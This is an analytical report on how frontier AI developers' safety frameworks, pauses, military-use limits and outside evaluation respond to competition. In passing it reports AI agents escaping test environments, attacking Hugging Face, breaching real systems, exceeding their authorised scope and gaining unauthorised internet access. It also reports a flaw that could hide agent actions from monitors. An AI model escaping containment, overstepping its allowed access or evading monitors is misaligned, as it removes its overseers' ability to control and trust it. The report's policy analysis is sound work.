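xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, which is more than most of its rivals do. But it does not connect those limits to specific safeguards, and the reviewers found no defined decision-maker and no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. A company in this position has no need for a competitor clause, because it has not bound itself to anything that it would need an exception from.

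Companies have begun to make pauses, as well as safeguards, conditional on what rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed an option to slow or pause frontier development. The institute notes that under both statements, slowing or pausing depended on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Even so, both later held back some work unilaterally.

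### The contested middle of Anthropic's appendix

Appendix A of version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy has the most explicit commitments about rivals of any policy discussed here. Two require delay. The first applies only once Anthropic has, or will soon have, what it calls a highly capable model, and the second only once it has one. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if computing power and better methods normally gave a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold improvement.

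The table shows what the appendix requires once Anthropic has such a model.

| Where Anthropic's rivals stand | Does the appendix require delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make that argument | Yes, until Anthropic's overall risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
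| At least one has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make that argument | No |
| The evidence is unclear | No |

Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay in the contested middle cases, where a close rival is careless or merely secretive. The leading American companies are so close together that a developer is most likely to face one of these cases.

The second condition is hard to meet when there are several rivals. Suppose four rivals have highly capable models and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that its model is safe. The chance that all four can is only 41 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had. The first condition can also lapse before Anthropic's safeguards are ready. If a rival with no safeguards catches up while Anthropic is delaying a model to finish them, the duty to delay ends.

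This gap follows from the staying argument, according to which a lone pause does harm in exactly these circumstances. A reader who accepts the argument will see the appendix as a careful statement of when it applies. But the gap also leaves the policy without a promise to delay where competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing there.

In a third commitment, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better than its own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund praise this commitment as support for a race to the top, but it does not cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

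The definition of a highly capable model may soon matter. METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in a year, which resembles the second test. But the policy compares progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and the doubling has to be plausibly due to automation, which Anthropic judges itself.

Both companies have kept revising their policies. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. It gave no date for the change and did not mention the competitor clause, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep it.

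### Safeguards in use

Weaker safety commitments would matter most if they led companies to protect their models less. The evidence on this is mixed, but the best-documented safeguards have become stronger.

Biological misuse is the clearest example. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections when it dropped the promise to pause, and version 3.1 commits the company to maintain or improve them. The protections include filters at least as strong as the originals, special access for trusted users whose work the filters would block, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of weapons, Anthropic says it will apply protections at least this strong to more uses of AI.

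But risk can rise even if a company keeps its safeguards in place. Suppose a filter stops 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. The one that gets through does more harm if the model can give expert help than if it can only repeat a textbook. For those more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly strong enough to resist state attackers, while in its own plan it promises protections at least as strong as today's. Anthropic is not weakening its current protections, but they could still fall behind as its models become more dangerous.

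OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and it has cut off more of its research systems from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring of models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

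A company copying its least careful rival would not accept a burden like that. But the change also showed how weak the earlier safeguards were. OpenAI's previous monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than they were in June, but part of the improvement came from fixing a gap that a careful company might not have had.

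Other evidence suggests that safeguards have weakened. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The institute found that no company had run trials on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which leaves that period largely unassessed. Some of these gaps are long-standing, so they are better evidence that safeguards are inadequate than that they have declined.

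#### Limits on military use

Companies have moved most clearly toward their less constrained competitors in what they let customers do with their models. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all previously banned military applications, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. This fits convergence better than anything in the record on biological weapons, because companies that had a limit gave it up and became more like those that never had it.

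The developers did not all end up with the same policy on military use. The institute quotes xAI's commitment to military use "without ideological constraints", while Anthropic kept the limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon. Someone who thinks democratic armies should have the best AI may not see looser military policies as a loss of safety, but the change does show that frontier developers can drop a constraint one after another in about two years.

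#### New reports and outside review

Companies have also given others more ways to see what they are doing. Anthropic's risk reports cover some models it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way. Employees with ordinary clearance receive the unredacted version. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, and it says it will try hard not to let lasting changes significantly increase risk. This makes it harder to weaken a safeguard unnoticed. But Anthropic still writes the reports and chooses what to redact, and Williams and Freund compare this to grading its own homework.

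Anthropic and OpenAI have also expanded their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from a test's results beyond its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to systems of many agents.

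The institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Outside review has grown, but it is not yet a reliable way to tell whether one company's safeguards are better than another's, and competitor clauses depend on someone being able to make that comparison.

### Did rivals cause the changes?

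If a company lowered a particular safeguard soon after a competitor had lowered its own, and gave that as the reason, this would be clear evidence that rivals caused the change. None of the changes described above happened this way. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy are both preparations for what a rival might do.

Anthropic's change had several causes. Its policy set a security standard that the company could not meet alone, so it would eventually have had to pause or rewrite the policy even if every rival had been careful. Cost and poor design therefore explain why something had to change, while rivals help explain why Anthropic rewrote the policy and kept going. Politics also mattered, because government help might have made the standard achievable.

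Competition does not explain everything about the new text. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above some level of capability. Anthropic's preference for flexibility better explains why it left these out. Anthropic was also already finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, which may be a more immediate reason it dropped that threshold.

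The other companies' reasons are harder to determine. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own exception and ten months before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, so only the first of those changes could have influenced it. Meta and Google DeepMind published new frameworks on 7 and 17 April 2026, within eight weeks of Anthropic's. The timing fits Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse, but Meta and Google DeepMind were also preparing for new American and European rules.

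OpenAI's revision shows how hard it is to tell whether a safety policy has been tightened or loosened. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. But *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change narrowed the policy and made no reference to rivals.

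OpenAI has since addressed manipulation in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Similarly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, but a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties, covers cyberattacks and nuclear threats. That framework applies mainly to models released to outside users, so it leaves out some of the internal uses that the risk reports cover.

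Most of the tightening also had causes other than competition. Anthropic added its biological safeguards because its own tests could no longer show that the risk was low. OpenAI added new monitoring after an attack by its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. New laws explain much of the rest. California already requires developers to report on catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information.

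Of these changes, the reversal on military work is the one most plausibly caused by competition, because a competitor can take a defence contract that a company refuses. But the customer was also pressing for fewer limits, and companies had a reason to want the money whether or not anyone else was bidding.

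## What rivals do when one developer holds back or leaves

The argument for staying assumes that rivals take over what a careful developer gives up, and that the developer's restraint doesn't change what rivals do. Four episodes since 2022 provide some evidence about these assumptions. However, nobody can observe what rivals would have done if the developer had decided differently. All four episodes involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and companies mostly publicise the sacrifices they want people to know about. The episodes can show that a reaction is possible, but they are too few to estimate the replacement fraction, which is the share of what a developer gives up that rivals take over.

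### An early Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Amodei says Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose not to release it. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast in February 2026 that releasing it might have started an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". He said this more than three years later, and the account suits the company, though he also said the decision was well documented.

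OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Amodei says Anthropic decided to hold back that same year, so its restraint delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by eleven months at most. The race he had hoped to avoid began anyway. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

In this case, a rival's product almost completely replaced the one Anthropic held back, but not in the way the staying argument usually describes, because Anthropic had no chatbot customers who could switch. OpenAI had built a similar product independently, and Amodei recalls that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. A developer in that position can influence when the public first gets a technology, but probably not whether it does.

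Rivals' standards don't seem to have risen or fallen. OpenAI released its chatbot when it was ready, and its competitors hurried to release theirs. If Anthropic's decision to wait did any good, it was by delaying the moment when everyone saw how many people wanted such a product. After ChatGPT's release, Anthropic could no longer delay that by waiting.

The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* argues that people who worry about "race dynamics" conflate several claims. A release might make rivals compete harder, and it might bring powerful AI closer, but someone could believe either claim without the other. Amodei's fear in 2022 was about competition, and ChatGPT's effect on Google suggests he was right that a popular release would increase it, though he couldn't prevent one.

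### Two limits on military use

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic estimates that it missed out on billions of dollars in business, but no court has awarded it damages, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

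The Pentagon was determined to leave Anthropic and had other suppliers, but it needed about seven months to switch. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close military relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker repeats. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the last classified work would soon move elsewhere.

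It is harder to tell whether anyone took over the uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with at least one supplier that has similar limits. But a department that wants an autonomous weapon needs only one willing company, and OpenAI's terms do not bind Google or xAI.

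The similarity also makes it puzzling that the Pentagon punished Anthropic and kept OpenAI. Anthropic's restrictions may be broader in practice. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development. The companies also differ on who should make decisions about military use. OpenAI says in its statement of principles that companies should help inform those decisions but not make them alone.

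#### The court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
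| Does the law require a bad motive on the developer's part? | Yes | No |
| Next step | The ruling left the other designation in place | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated the company's right to free speech. The Washington judges did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

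The government's evidence was fairly thin. It showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear of a refusal during active operations was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

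On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In the worked example, a developer that keeps its constraints loses only customers, but here the customer also used its legal power against the developer. If the Washington ruling stands, any developer that builds limits into a model for the military risks the same treatment. OpenAI still published its own military limits in July, four months after the designation.

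#### Whose model was more careful?

The argument for staying assumes that the company that takes over the work will be less careful. A November test by the evaluation firm Vals AI complicates that assumption. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, the firm showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses to plain requests.

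Anthropic's models had also become much more likely to mark targets. In satellite images, Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6 percent of responses in the 2025 version and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent, while xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent. When the researchers used real photographs of an Iranian town where a school stands beside a military compound, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of responses, and OpenAI's three models never marked it.

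Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was building more safeguards. Its usage rules, announced on 8 October, already prohibited customers from using Claude to build targeting software. The test measures how readily a model labels pictures, a small part of what an army might want from it, and military versions may behave differently. Still, moving this kind of work from Claude to Grok might not have made it more dangerous.

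### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the top tier for cyberattack capability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its work on the model until it had the safeguards the framework requires. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in part of its training, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

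OpenAI interrupted its research for longer in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

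Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company said on 31 August that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks and had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. Its models had breached real systems during tests.

Other developers kept releasing models in the meantime. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

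This supports the premise that rivals continue, but it is poor evidence that they win the customers a developer gives up by holding back. Companies prepare a major release for months, so Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have gone ahead whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models throughout the pause, so its customers had no need to leave. The shelved model is a better test because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, but nobody outside the company knows how many customers that product would have won.

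OpenAI also gave up a stock market listing in 2026. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman said this was because the company had too much safety work to do. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing before. If both companies had listed, some of Anthropic's investors might have bought OpenAI shares instead, but Anthropic could still have raised just as much.

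#### What caused the pauses

Both companies paused because of their own incidents and test results, not a rival's restraint, so the summer's pauses are little evidence of whether restraint spreads. They do show that a developer will sometimes stop while its rivals continue, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident.

Developers may respond more to a rival's accident than to its restraint. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own. Anthropic's November delay, which no incident of its own had prompted, fits that advice. But the delay also followed months of political pressure and the company's own call for a slowdown, and these could explain it equally well.

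OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

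A developer that pauses alone can therefore make people safer even if no rival joins it. OpenAI repaired its own systems and helped everyone who uses Brotli. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is about pauses long enough for a developer to lose its place at the frontier, and OpenAI's 11-day pause was much too short for that.

### A promise that a rival matched

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Musk endorsed it an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to slow down, and he promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

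Safety frameworks spread faster than any earlier safety practice. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed after three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after seventeen. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, so Meta, at least, had a reason to publish one besides Anthropic's example. In December 2025, METR published an updated list of the components that the companies' frameworks share.

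Outside testing is harder to trace to one company. In October 2025, METR reviewed an OpenAI testing method and an Anthropic risk report within a week of each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. So Altman was promising to expand something OpenAI already did.

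#### What the companies delivered

Anthropic took 33 days to give a METR team its new access, and OpenAI signed agreements with its evaluators after 65 days. The arrangements differ, although the companies had made similar promises.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
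| Access | Similar to an employee's, for the METR team | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
| Example of the work | METR assesses risk and publishes the results | Six people from Apollo spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord calls for much less than employee-like access. More companies accepted this weaker version, which OpenAI could then meet without keeping the stronger promise.

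The agreement gives Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

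In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over their contact with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. If the two are right, employees may hesitate to tell evaluators about problems, which would make access to employees less useful than it seems.

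Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work.

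#### Why OpenAI matched it

Within hours of Anthropic's promise, its closest competitor made a similar one, and both companies then did at least part of what they had promised. This is the clearest evidence against the premise that a developer's choices don't affect its rivals.

But neither company had to give up much. Evaluators take up staff time and can embarrass a developer, but they don't stop it from training or selling its next model. Matching a long pause would mean giving up far more. Berkowitz also points to pressure on every developer, with elections 51 days away and legislators demanding action on AI. A public promise could help a company avoid stricter rules, whether or not a rival had made one.

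Restraint that slows a developer down has attracted fewer imitators. On 12 September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier development without waiting for government, and said a refusal would show they only wanted rules that favoured them. Anthropic's delay and its November pause in general releases partly met his challenge. Neither OpenAI nor Google had matched these steps when Anthropic announced them, and it will take months to see whether they do.

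### How much delay an exit could buy

If the leading developer leaves, the next advance comes when the runner-up reaches the same point, so the delay can be no longer than the time by which the runner-up trailed. If any other developer leaves, the advance arrives on schedule.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a one-point lead equals about 26 days, and a developer three points ahead could delay progress at the frontier by about eleven weeks if it left. This roughly fits Amodei's estimate of a few months.

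An exit might also slow everyone a little, because developers learn from one another. Suppose the departing company contributed a quarter of the industry's progress and rivals replaced 80 percent of that contribution by hiring its researchers and winning its customers. Progress would then be 5 percent slower, and an advance that would have taken two years would take about five weeks longer. Adding the delay from the lost lead would bring the total to about four months.

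Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a single company's departure would not gain nearly that much time. Based on his estimate of the American lead, Chinese developers would catch up in 6 to 12 months even if every American developer stopped. OpenAI likewise expects powerful cyber capabilities to spread beyond a few American developers soon, as techniques circulate and competitors adapt.

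Four months could still be useful, since OpenAI found and fixed several serious flaws in 11 days. But a developer that leaves has no say in how others use the time. It might do more good by staying and delaying its own releases by a few weeks, if it kept its safeguards and used the time to improve them.

### Whether reckless developers are also less capable

The case for staying is much weaker if careless developers are bad at building AI, because they could not take over a careful company's work. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that nobody should count on reckless companies being incompetent. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for seven years, and Boeing's management downplayed a known flaw in an aircraft whose crashes killed 346 people. Both remain giants in very competitive industries. The page's AI example is xAI,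 which won a Defense Department contract in July 2025 while its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These examples show that a company can cut corners and stay large, but not how often this happens, since few people remember careless firms that failed early. Volkswagen and Boeing were also already large before their scandals, which cost them a great deal.

AI developers with better safety grades currently also have better models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which received a C+ and a C in the Future of Life Institute's July index, had the two top-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. xAI and DeepSeek, which each received an F, ranked lower. But this is only a handful of companies, and successful ones can afford larger safety teams. A higher grade also does not rule out recklessness, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month the safety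 index appeared.

Some carelessness makes a product worse. A model that ignores the limits of its task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, is dangerous and also annoys paying customers. But almost no customer would notice a missing filter against biological weapons. Competition therefore discourages some kinds of recklessness and rewards others, including some of the most dangerous.

The worked example shows that a reckless developer can bring the others to its own risk level only if it is also a serious competitor. Suppose C, the least careful developer, is so far behind that nobody leaving A or B would choose it. If A leaves, all its customers go to B, whose risk level is 0.5, so A's limit is 0.5 instead of 0.65. If A weakens its constraints that far, B's limit is also 0.5, and the weakening stops there. If C is good enough to win all of A's customers, A's limit is 0.8 from the start.
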